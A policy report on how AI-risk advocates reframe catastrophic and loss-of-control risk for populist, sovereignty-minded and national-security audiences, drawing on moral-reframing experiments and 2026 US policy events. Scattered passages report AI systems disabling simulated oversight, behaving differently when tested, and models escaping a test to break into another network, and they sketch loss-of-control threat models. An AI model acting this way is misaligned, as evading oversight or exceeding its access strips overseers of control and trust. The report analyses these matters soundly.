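# Reframing AI risk for sovereignty-minded and populist audiences

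## The audiences, the advocates and the message they are changing

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that artificial intelligence causes mass death or lasting damage to society, through misuse or through systems acting against human wishes. For years, the people most worried about it appealed to governments through expert statements, summits and proposals for international rules. In 2025 and 2026 some of them, chiefly in the United States, began to argue for similar policies by appealing instead to national security, hostility to Big Tech, the protection of children and "America First". They hope to reach voters and officials who were unmoved or repelled by the earlier appeals.

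The frame changes in such a case. A frame is the aspect of an issue that a message stresses, and it suggests what the problem is, who caused it and what to do. For example, if a chatbot encourages a teenager to harm himself, a speaker can present the chatbot as a defective product or as evidence that developers cannot steer what they build. The two descriptions lead towards different laws, although the facts are the same.

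### The fear behind the message

Catastrophic AI risk divides into misuse and loss of control, and much of the argument over reframing depends on distinguishing the two. In a misuse case, a person remains in charge, as when a terrorist gets a model's help with a pathogen. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system that acts against their wishes. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, similarly describes humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

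The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, adds the condition that regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, three things would have to occur together. The system would have to be able to evade oversight, carry out long plans and resist countermeasures. It would also have to tend to use those abilities against people's intentions, a tendency that can arise when training rewards an imperfect stand-in for its developers' actual goal. And people would have to deploy it somewhere with enough access to do serious harm, such as a power grid or a cloud computing platform.

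Experts disagree sharply about how likely loss of control is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The same report, whose evidence stops in December 2025, described laboratory tests in which models switched off simulated oversight after researchers told them to reach a goal "at all costs", but it concluded that systems of that date could not cause loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) still found such scenarios only weakly plausible, and took this as a reason to continue monitoring rather than drop the subject.

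*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a wider definition that includes scenarios in which people passively cede control to AI. This is convenient for campaigners, because a complaint that people are handing their decisions to machines is much closer to ordinary politics than a story about a program that resists shutdown.

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so they already exist and a government could test them. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks, and several companies aim to build it. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support.

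### Two audiences

Populists divide society into the people and an elite that exploits or ignores them. In Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who now campaigns against AI companies, draws this division when she says Big Tech has bought off officials from Washington down to the county commissions, but "what they cannot buy off is the people". Populism is not confined to one party. Straight Arrow News' *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat* covers both Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. Both want the federal government to regulate AI, but Casar wants Congress to write limits on concentrated power, while Bannon wants a president to use power against the industry directly.

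Sovereignty-minded voters and officials, by contrast, distrust foreign governments and supranational bodies (organisations such as the United Nations that claim some authority above the nation state). Speaking as head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, Kratsios (2026) put their position bluntly in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*: "We totally reject global governance of AI."

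Many Trump supporters belong to both camps, but the two loyalties can lead them to support opposite domestic policies. In May 2026, more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, signed a letter asking for government approval of powerful models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the prevailing view inside the White House was instead that America will win the AI race by keeping regulation light. The America First Policy Institute (2025) had already named its own $10 million AI programme "Winning the AI Race". So readers can infer very little about someone's position on AI policy from the words "America First" alone.

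### Why the older pitch puts them off

The best-known example of the older pitch is a one-sentence statement announced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). It said in May 2023 that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, added that the task would require global action. The tone was similar two years later in the UN Security Council debate *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), where Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "coherent global regulatory frameworks" and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported international red lines and agreements that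 countries could verify. The older pitch also includes proposals for a treaty or for a global AI agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

A sovereignty-minded official would object to nearly every part of this. Kratsios dismissed such international efforts as either symbolic or "a sacrifice of national self-determination". He mocked rules that trade a country's capacity to build for "the self-satisfaction of technocrats", and he warned that a focus on speculative risks entrenches the dominant companies. He also argued that regulation in the name of safety is what raises the danger of tyranny. After he took the same position at the United Nations in September 2025, Axios (2025) pointed out that the United States may therefore stay outside any global agreement for dealing with an AI disaster.

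New vocabulary can answer only some objections. An official who dislikes the word "global" might accept a domestic test under another name. But an official who thinks an international regulator would take decisions away from Washington is right about the proposal, however it is worded.

Populists probably object more to the people asking for the treaty than to the treaty itself. This is an inference from how populists talk about elites, not a measured effect, but it fits the campaigners' history. The 2023 signatories were largely professors and executives, and some of the executives ran the companies building the technology. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes a decade in which wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Joe Allen, a former editor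 on Bannon's *War Room* programme, told Transformer that he never accepted the forecast of collective ruin from those he calls "doomers", but he did find their warnings compelling enough to build a social movement on.

### The advocates

Six organisations are prominent in the effort to reach these audiences.

- The Future of Life Institute, an AI policy think-tank, organised the superintelligence statement and funds online creators who make videos about AI safety.
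- The Center for AI Safety does research and advocacy on what it calls societal-scale risk, and it incubated Humans First.
- The AI Policy Institute polls American voters and briefs lawmakers of both parties, with much of its focus, by its own description, on the risk of humanity losing control of AI.
- The Alliance for Secure AI, under the former Tea Party organiser Brendan Steinhauser, sets out to educate policymakers and the public about advanced AI.
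- Humans First began in March 2026 as a cross-party group and became a conservative one a month later under Kremer, who had helped organise the rally that preceded the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021.
- ControlAI, a British non-profit, sponsors YouTube videos about the danger of superintelligent AI.

Critics dispute how independent some of these groups are of their donors and of one another. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Kremer explained the change at Humans First by saying that left and right work in completely different ways and that "our lexicon is different". Reframing involves more than vocabulary, however, because the movement's new allies do not necessarily share its most extreme fears, as The Philadelphia Inquirer observed. When they don't, campaigners have to decide whether to argue for those fears or leave them out.

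### Translation, substitution and sequencing

"Reframing" therefore covers practices that lead listeners to believe different things. The distinction that follows and its three labels are this report's, not the campaigners'.

Translation means stating the same concern in the audience's own vocabulary. Humans in Control, a cross-partisan group looking ahead to the 2028 election, includes among its principles that "we should not build AI we cannot control". This makes the original claim without the jargon. The group also keeps the older policy, a verifiable international agreement, as its ultimate aim.

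Substitution means arguing for the same policy from a different concern. In Townhall's *Why Conservatives Must Lead on Securing AI*, Steinhauser opens with AI's threat to humanity, but he then argues from Silicon Valley's left-wing leanings, censorship, surveillance, hostile states, and a bioweapon that could kill hundreds of millions of people. He never describes an AI system escaping its makers. The bioweapon is still a catastrophic risk, so a writer can leave out loss of control and still warn of catastrophe. Substitution doesn't imply insincerity either, since Steinhauser, who came up through Tea Party politics, may well fear both Big Tech and rogue AI.

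Sequencing starts from a concern the audience already has and moves from it to catastrophic risk. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) come close to writing a manual for it. They take extinction seriously, but they advise campaigners to lead with jobs and children. They argue that mobilisation around everyday worries would raise AI's political importance and create "policy demand" for structural measures. They leave open whether a parent who joins over chatbots ever comes to care about loss of control. If that never happens, the approach amounts to substitution, because the everyday concern has replaced catastrophic risk.

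One way to tell the cases apart is to imagine that the stated problem has been fixed. If every chatbot became safe for children, a supporter won through child safety alone would no longer have a reason to back tests for loss of control, but a supporter won by translation still would.

### One demand, five arguments

Pre-release testing checks a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its developer releases it. Suppose a campaigner wants the US government to require this testing for frontier models. The arguments in the table are illustrations, not quotations.

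| Ground | The argument in a line | What testers would look for | Does it contain the loss-of-control claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk | A system that escapes human control could kill everyone, so check first that people can stop it. | Deception, evasion of oversight, self-copying, resistance to shutdown | Yes |
| National security | Hostile states and terrorists could turn the model into a weapon. | Help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons | Only if the speaker adds it |
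| Big Tech's power | Unelected executives should not experiment on the public and mark their own work. | Whatever the company has an interest in hiding | Only if the speaker adds it |
| Children's safety | No company should release a chatbot that manipulates children. | Sexual content, encouragement of self-harm | No |
| American sovereignty | Americans should govern America, not foreign powers and not machines. | Foreign influence, or whether US authorities can shut the system down | Only while "machines" stays in the sentence |

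The extinction version is harder to test for, because models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and good behaviour in tests may not predict behaviour afterwards. The danger also begins before release, since a system that nobody can shut down is dangerous inside the laboratory that built it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Leaders Letter on OpenAI Hugging Face Incident* (2026) asked for transparency about companies' internal capabilities as well as evaluation before deployment.

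A national-security advocate can win a real testing regime without any of this. The Miami Herald reported that the same organisation separately urged the administration to vet models for cyberattack and weapons-development capabilities. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) described an option that would put intelligence and cybersecurity officials in charge of the review. Government bodies already differ in focus. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* notes that South Korea's AI safety institute has loss of control within its mandate, while the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation focuses primarily on weapons and cybersecurity. A model could pass an American-style review without being tested for whether it resists shutdown.

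The mismatch is greater with Big Tech. Populists fear that the wrong people control AI, and that fear would apply just as much to a company whose systems obeyed it perfectly. The fear of losing control is that nobody controls AI. A speaker can hold both fears, but the second does not follow from the first. Sharing4Good's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, backed by a cross-party coalition, includes both, pairing an attack on concentrated power with a call for "trustworthy and controllable AI tools".

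The child-safety version may not even apply to the right models. A chatbot far less capable than frontier models can still harm a child, and a company might satisfy the testers by adding an age check and a content filter without changing the underlying model.

Sovereignty is the least settled of the five. Kratsios defines real AI sovereignty as owning and using the best technology for one's own people, which is a reason to build and buy faster. But Bengio told the UN Security Council that people must not surrender their "human and national sovereignty" to AI companies or their systems, and the psychologist Geoffrey Miller warned a national-conservative conference about uncontrollable AI. On that reading, a country that cannot switch off an AI system has stopped governing itself, and the argument depends entirely on the claim that people could lose control of AI.

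Actual appeals mix these versions. Gizmodo and WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems* reported passages from the Humans First letter that cite dangers to critical infrastructure, biosecurity, children, workers and the American "way of life". None of those passages mentions a system escaping human control.

### Chronology

- **May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement.
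- **July 2025:** The US Senate votes 99–1 to drop a measure blocking state AI laws, as Straight Arrow News recounts.
- **September 2025:** Kratsios rejects global AI governance at the United Nations.
- **October 2025:** The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* lists Bannon among the signatories.
- **March–April 2026:** Humans First launches, then turns conservative.
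- **May 2026:** Trump allies ask for mandatory testing.
- **September 2026:** Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for an industry-wide slowdown. Trump calls AI risk a "HOAX". Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders headline one assembly in Washington, as Nicastro (2026), in *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, reports.

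## How reframing is meant to persuade, and its record on other issues

Campaigners who recast AI risk for conservatives are using a technique that psychologists have tested for more than a decade, mostly on climate change. Moral reframing means arguing for a policy from values the audience already holds, even if the speaker supports it for different reasons. Early experiments suggested it was powerful. Larger and stricter ones have since found effects of a few percentage points or none, and they provide little evidence that conservatives need a separate message.

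### Why a familiar value might change a mind

The technique rests on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into five domains: harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. American liberals tend to put more weight than conservatives on harm and fairness, and conservatives more on loyalty, authority and purity. *The moral roots of environmental attitudes* (Feinberg and Willer, 2013) argued that environmental campaigners therefore speak mainly to their own side. Coders for the study rated 51 online videos and 232 newspaper opinion pieces, and appeals to harm outweighed appeals to any other domain.

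A conservative who hears such an appeal may have nothing against clean rivers, but the argument offers few reasons of the kind that usually persuade him. A reframed appeal ties the same policy to a value he already holds, such as loyalty. If it works, he comes to see the policy as an expression of that value and therefore supports it more.

Advocates seldom do this unprompted. In *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015), Feinberg and Willer asked 93 liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would convince conservatives, with a chance of a $50 bonus for success. Only 9% appealed to a distinctively conservative value, and 34% contradicted one. Conservatives asked to persuade liberals to support English as the official language did no better. Yet when other participants were shown two ready-made arguments, 64% of liberals and 85% of conservatives picked out the one designed for the other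 side. These results lend some support to Amy Kremer's remark that left and right have different lexicons, and to the practice of letting conservatives write for conservatives.

### The early results

In the 2013 paper's main experiment, 308 volunteers read one of three texts. One described the harm people do to the environment, another (the purity text) described how filthy and contaminated the environment has become, and the third was a history of neckties. After the purity text, the more conservative participants scored about 0.6 points higher on environmental attitudes than after the harm text, and about 0.4 points higher than after the necktie text. The gap between liberals and conservatives on that measure nearly disappeared. Support for environmental laws followed a similar pattern, although the difference between the purity and necktie texts fell just short of statistical significance.

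Conservatives who read the purity text also expressed more belief in global warming, even though the text's pictures showed smog, dirty water and a forest full of rubbish. This modestly supports sequencing, because concern about pollution seems to have carried over to a different environmental claim.

The 2015 paper extended the method to four other subjects, two of them conservative causes presented to liberals. All the shifts in the table are on five-point scales.

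| Policy | Reframed argument | Sample | Shift in the target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable Care Act | Purity: uninsured people mean more infection | 258 | Conservatives, +0.38 over a fairness argument |
| High military spending | Fairness: the forces help poor people advance | 306 | Liberals, +0.52 over a loyalty and authority argument |
| Same-sex marriage | Loyalty: gay couples are patriotic Americans | 261 | Conservatives, +0.58 over a fairness argument and +0.52 over a neutral text |
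| English as official language | Fairness: immigrants would face less discrimination | 278 | Liberals, +0.42 over a neutral text |

In the marriage experiment, conservatives also rated the loyalty argument as closer to their own values, and those ratings statistically accounted for part of its effect. This is the paper's best evidence for the proposed mechanism.

Half a point on a five-point scale is a large effect for a few hundred words of text. But few of these participants resembled the audience of Steve Bannon's *War Room*. The samples leaned liberal, and the researchers estimated effects for "conservatives" at one standard deviation to the right of the average participant. In the 2013 experiment, that point was about 4.4 on a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4, so the estimate applies to people barely right of centre.

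The experiments closest to "America First" messaging were run by Christopher Wolsko and two co-authors. They presented conservation and climate change as matters of patriotism, authority and purity, alongside images of flags and bald eagles. According to OSU-Cascades' *Framing discourse around conservative values shifts climate change attitudes* (2016), conservatives' attitudes became more favourable, while liberals' did not noticeably change. Wolsko said the finding did not justify manipulating people, and recommended language that includes both sides' values.

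### Who delivers the message

Conservative readers of a patriotic appeal may assume that a fellow conservative wrote it, as Feinberg and Willer acknowledged, so the effect of the value is hard to separate from the effect of the messenger. Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman, told The Christian Science Monitor in *GOP group aims to educate fellow Republicans on climate change* that he once knew nothing about climate change "except that Al Gore was for [action on] it", and that this was enough to end his interest. A trusted messenger is supposed to reduce such suspicion so that the audience will consider the claim.

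Inglis later appeared in the main field test of the idea. According to The Journalist's Resource, Matthew Goldberg and three colleagues ran online video advertisements for a month in 2019 in two competitive congressional districts, one in Missouri and one in Georgia. They showed the videos in randomly chosen zip codes. Besides Inglis, the speakers included an evangelical climate scientist and a retired Air Force general who called climate change a threat to national security. The researchers then surveyed 1,600 residents, including 540 Republicans. Among Republicans in the areas that received the videos, 40% said global warming was real, compared with 33% elsewhere. They were also more likely to say that humans were causing it (29% compared with 19%) and that it would harm future generations (41% compared with 25%).

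If those Republicans divided about evenly between the two groups, each gap has a sampling error of roughly seven or eight points either way. The seven-point difference could be chance, but the sixteen-point one almost certainly is not. The comparison group saw no climate videos, so the experiment cannot show that a general persuades Republicans better than a professor would with the same script. *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives’ Pro-Environmentalism?* (Kim, Hammond and Milfont, 2023) cites two experiments that varied the messenger's politics directly and found no benefit from matching the messenger's politics to the audience's.

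### What happened when others tried

Some of the evidence against reframing is as old as the evidence for it. In December 2010, communication researchers randomly assigned 1,127 Americans to read news articles that presented climate change as a danger to the environment, public health or national security. Readers clicked on the sentences that made them hopeful or angry. The health article raised the most hope. The national-security article provoked the most anger, notably among people who doubted or dismissed climate change, most of whom leaned conservative. One of the two sentences that angered them most reported the Pentagon's view that global warming was likely to harm national security.

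The researchers suspected that these readers saw an attempt to co-opt a value they cared about, but did not test this explanation. They also measured emotions, and a reader can be angry without changing position. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a security argument is the safe choice for a conservative audience.

In *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, Bernauer and McGrath (2016) describe two experiments with 1,664 Americans. They justified climate policy by its benefits for the economy, community life or health instead of by its reduction of climate risk. None of these alternatives consistently raised support among participants as a whole or among sceptics. Bernauer and McGrath advised governments to keep climate risk as the main justification, because promoting an unproven argument would divert money and public attention from the established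 one.

They also found that a considerable share of people who did not think climate change was serious still supported government action against it. This suggests that people can support a policy without accepting the danger behind it, and substitution relies on that possibility.

Kim and colleagues then tried to reproduce the moral-values result under stricter conditions. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance and checked that readers recognised the value in each message. They randomly assigned 705 Americans to read an environmental appeal based on loyalty, authority or purity, or one with no added moral language. None of the three moral appeals narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives in intentions to conserve or willingness to receive more information. They also mention an unpublished, unsuccessful attempt to replicate one of Wolsko's experiments.

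This does not wholly contradict the early work. Feinberg and Willer compared a purity message with a harm message or a text about neckties, whereas Kim and colleagues measured what moral words add to an appeal that is already environmental. Kim and colleagues also asked about personal habits such as composting, not about laws. But campaigners usually choose between two ways of making the same case, and the newer comparison is more useful for that choice. *Green and Good?* (2024), another preregistered experiment, with 715 adults, likewise found no gain in policy support from matching a climate message to people's moral priorities, although participants did judge mismatched messages less effective.

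The largest tests are megastudies, which compare many messages in a single sample. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) first ran five replications of three well-known strategies and found limited evidence that they were persuasive. After a journal accepted their plan, they tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Willer was among the researchers, so the study was not run by hostile critics. Six messages shifted several attitudes by one to four percentage points. The purity message produced the megastudy's largest rise in concern, about 2.5 points.

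The messages were about as persuasive to Democrats as to Republicans. This helps campaigners but is a problem for the theory, which predicts that appeals to conservative values should work mainly on conservatives. Reynolds (2024), in *Here's why we should frame being green as red, white, and blue*, reported similar research in which appeals to patriotism and to preserving the status quo encouraged climate action across the political spectrum. A good patriotic message may therefore work on nearly everyone, and Republicans may respond about as well to a good message that wasn't designed for them.

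The second megastudy gives more support to moral reframing. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 ways of prompting public, political and financial advocacy among 31,324 US residents. Feinberg, Willer and a colleague supplied a text about saving America's natural wonders from pollution, which was among the most effective and had positive effects among Republicans as well. The most consistently effective intervention, which appealed to no partisan value, told people that collective action has worked before and that taking part feels good. It raised advocacy by up to ten points.

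### Opposing frames

Nearly all these experiments gave people one message and asked for their opinion immediately, but in politics opponents respond. McCright and colleagues (2016) tested the effect of an opposing message and found that denying climate change lowered belief in it, most of all among conservatives, the audience that reframing is designed to win over.

Bernauer and McGrath gave a related explanation for their own null result. People in an experiment have already heard years of competing claims about climate change and tend to seek out information that agrees with what they think, so reading one more paragraph changes little.

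Support can also fade after a campaign seems to have won it. Rode and Ditto (2021) point to the Green New Deal, a package of climate policies that both liberals and conservatives supported at first, but that conservatives came to oppose over time.

### Agreement, priority and action

A voter can agree that a danger is real, rank it below ten other issues, and never hold a politician to account for it. A shift in a survey may therefore not be political progress, though campaigners and journalists often treat it that way. By 2020, 73% of Americans believed that global warming was happening. Yet Scimex's *Clue Republicans in on climate change with the carrot, not stick* cites research in which only 22% of Republicans, compared with 83% of Democrats, wanted the president and Congress to give it high priority.

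Most framing experiments measure whether people agree with a message, and there is much less evidence on whether framing changes how much priority they give the issue. For example, the gains that The Journalist's Resource reports from Goldberg's advertisements were in Republicans' beliefs about global warming, and the study did not measure how long those gains lasted.

Studies disagree on whether reframing changes behaviour. None of the messages that Voelkel and colleagues tested increased donations to environmental causes. However, The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) reports that the purity appeal in the other megastudy moved Republicans to financial action, such as donating or committing to divest. In an older experiment that Feinberg and Willer cite, conservatives recycled more after an appeal to loyalty, authority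 and purity, and the effects persisted over 14 weeks. But recycling takes little effort and doesn't require people to break with their party.

None of these experiments measured what politicians do. Bernauer and McGrath assume that elected officials have strong incentives to adopt what most voters want, but that incentive is weak when the voters who agree don't much care. Personal experience can also influence politicians. Inglis told The Christian Science Monitor that what he saw on congressional trips to Antarctica and the Great Barrier Reef helped to change his mind.

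### What the record predicts for AI

Reframing should work better on AI than it has on climate change. Bernauer and McGrath expected framing to work best on people who know little about an issue or hold weak or ambivalent views, and many voters still fit that description on AI. Party positions are also less settled, as the alliance of Bannon and Bernie Sanders suggests. A conservative hearing about loss of control for the first time has no prominent Democrat like Al Gore to react against, so the first messages may shift opinion by more than the one to four points that climate messages do now.

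Opponents of AI regulation could also win over undecided voters with populist arguments, such as Michael Kratsios's warning that safety rules entrench the dominant companies. If Republican leaders unite behind that argument, the debate is more likely to resemble the one over the Green New Deal than the Senate's 99–1 vote to leave state AI laws alone.

Security language is especially risky with people who already regard AI catastrophe as a hoax. They most resemble the climate doubters whom the Pentagon's warning angered, and they may see an appeal to national defence as a trick. The risk is probably smaller with people who have no fixed view. Even with them, the climate experiments suggest that campaigners can expect only a few points of extra agreement, and there is little reason to expect that agreement alone to change how anyone votes, in an election or in Congress.

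## Presenting AI risk as a national-security threat

Security language may irritate sceptical voters, as the Pentagon's climate warning did in 2010, but its main audience is officials, who can act before voters care. In June 2026 the US government used security arguments to force two of the world's most capable AI models off the market within hours. The frame can produce strong measures, but in most cases an alarming event prompted them, and the official text that followed dealt with hackers and hostile states, not with AI systems that escape human control.

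### How an issue becomes a security issue

Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival, so that exceptional measures seem justified. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. A speaker with some authority declares that something valuable will not survive unless people act at once. The attempt succeeds only if the relevant audience agrees. The speaker can then break rules that normally bind politics, for example by acting in secret or without a vote.

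The theory applies whether or not the threat is real, because a government can ignore a grave danger or securitize an imaginary one. Buzan and his co-authors were wary of securitization and usually preferred to return an issue to ordinary politics, where people can argue about it.

Each step has a counterpart in AI. The most important speakers are those defence officials already trust, such as Eric Schmidt, who ran Google and later chaired a congressional commission on AI and national security. The audience is small, since a president and a few agency heads can accept the argument on everyone else's behalf. The exceptional measures range from secret tests to sabotage of another country's data centres.

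The hardest part of presenting AI risk as a national-security threat is deciding what to protect. The 2023 extinction statement was about humanity's survival, but security arguments usually concern the state's. An AI system that nobody can control threatens both, while a hostile power with better AI threatens only the state. The obvious defence against that power is to build better AI at home, so an official can fully accept the security argument and conclude that the country should develop AI faster.

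### The strategy and its policies

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is the most ambitious attempt to include loss of control in a security argument. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. The paper names three threats: rival states, terrorists and uncontrolled AI.

They argue that control could erode gradually as companies and armies come to depend on automation too heavily to switch it off. Someone could also release a capable AI agent without safeguards. They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up research only tenfold overall, a decade of progress would take a year. They expect that people who ran such a process at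 full speed would probably lose control of it.

"Superintelligence Strategy" explains why a hard-headed government should care about AI risk by describing a state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence. The rival could dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and would put everyone in danger if it loses control. Both outcomes give the watching state a reason to sabotage the project by hacking it or, in the extreme, attacking its data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that the threat of sabotage deters each power from openly bidding for dominance. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

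A general who thinks loss of control is science fiction can still accept the national-security argument, because fear of domination by a rival is enough to support it. This makes the argument useful with sceptical audiences, but it also limits what they learn, since someone persuaded only by that fear has a reason to stop a rival's AI project but no reason to slow his own.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials who regard defeat as worse than catastrophe might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI. Before the first atomic test, by contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues still reject a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it and nobody could verify compliance. They also reject an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence,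 because China could see it from space and might attack it.

At home, the frame mainly yields four policies.

**Testing by security agencies.** People who know how attacks on power grids work are best placed to judge whether a model could help an attacker break into one. Their review can leave out loss of control.

*Superintelligence Strategy* compares advanced AI chips to uranium and proposes controlling their export by tracking them, stopping smugglers and building in features that reveal their location. This would slow foreign projects, whatever their purpose, but would do nothing about an accident inside an American laboratory.

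Concerns about espionage and about AI escaping human control overlap most in the protection of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights effectively has the model. Defences against spies stealing the weights should also hinder a model that tries to copy itself elsewhere.

Incident reports let a government respond to events it might otherwise never hear about. Whether they help with loss of control depends on whether the definition of an incident includes a model breaking out of a test, or only thefts and attacks.

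The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, took this programme to the Trump administration when the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration's AI Action Plan RFI* describes a submission based on the strategy's three pillars of deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. The fund asked for tougher chip controls with mandatory location checks, more intelligence on foreign AI projects, offensive cyber capabilities and stronger reporting requirements for frontier developers. It also suggested that the government might use its AI Safety Institute to enforce export controls.

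The fund's summary never mentions loss of control, although the fund's founder had just co-written a long passage on how people might lose control of AI. The closest it comes is a reference to "high-risk" foreign programmes and to "potential risks" from new models. This is substitution, because an official who read only the summary would learn that AI is dangerous when other people have it, but not that it might escape human control.

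The White House's July 2025 plan recommended exploring location checks for chips, but members of Congress had also proposed them, so the fund cannot take sole credit. The plan also called for research into controlling AI systems, a modest sign that a document devoted to winning the AI race can still include this concern.

### New names for two institutes

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, three days after Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Politics explains the change better than events do, because no accident had prompted it and "security" was a word that both London and Washington could use.

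The institute's new name changed its public justification more than its research. The British government gave weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse as examples of the new focus, all forms of misuse. But the institute kept researching loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched an international fund for work on AI alignment, the problem of making systems act as people intend.

The American change, in June 2025, was not the same move, though it is often described that way. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name with neither "safety" nor "security" in it. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had long used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The new centre kept the job of examining models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. But Lutnick's complaint shows that a conservative official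 can see the security argument itself as a pretext, much as some climate doubters seem to have done.

### The June 2026 order

A year later the administration went further, with an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* identifies the trigger as Anthropic's announcement in April that its new model, Mythos, had exceptional hacking abilities. Trump hesitated over the order; O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that he had postponed a ceremony for a similar policy less than two weeks earlier.

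Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies first develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the section setting out this process authorises a licensing requirement.

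The security frame helped determine the order's contents, even if Mythos determined its timing. The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so it would exclude a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone design a pathogen, as well as one that merely resisted shutdown. The order does not mention loss of control. Its section on crime tells prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to break into computers, which assumes a human culprit. Within two months, OpenAI models had escaped a test and broken into another company's network without being instructed to do so.

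The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of an apparent shift from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattack. But it also describes a presidential memorandum, issued three days later, that directs national-security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Control therefore remains a concern in the rules for the government's own systems. The armed forces have an obvious interest in machines that obey orders, and officials can accept this without any theory of superintelligence.

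People with different aims welcomed the order. The America First Policy Institute praised it for combining AI dominance with voluntary testing (Mahmood 2026, *AFPI Responds to New AI EO*). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said he liked it because companies could comply without delaying a release (Zeballos-Roig 2026, *Washington wants to scrutinize the AI industry*). But Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat, called the "largely voluntary and classified approach" insufficient.

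### Two models disappear

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a confidential letter requiring it to deny all foreign nationals access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the public version of Mythos. A letter from five Democratic senators describes what followed (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). The ban covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. After private negotiations, some trusted partners regained access to Mythos on 26 June, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

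The immediate cause seems to have been small. The senators say the government cited an undisclosed concern, which it later described as a narrow jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the jailbreak report apparently came from Amazon, and the government made its decision without a formal test or agreed threshold. Transformer also could not tell whether safety was the motive. The administration was already on bad terms with Anthropic, and the Defense Department had been trying for months to designate the company a "supply chain risk".

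The legal basis was weak too, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. The department cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, but applied it to foreigners in general and did not say what the military use was. It also had to treat access to a model as an export, even though users who query a model never see its weights or code. Export rules have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside their scope.

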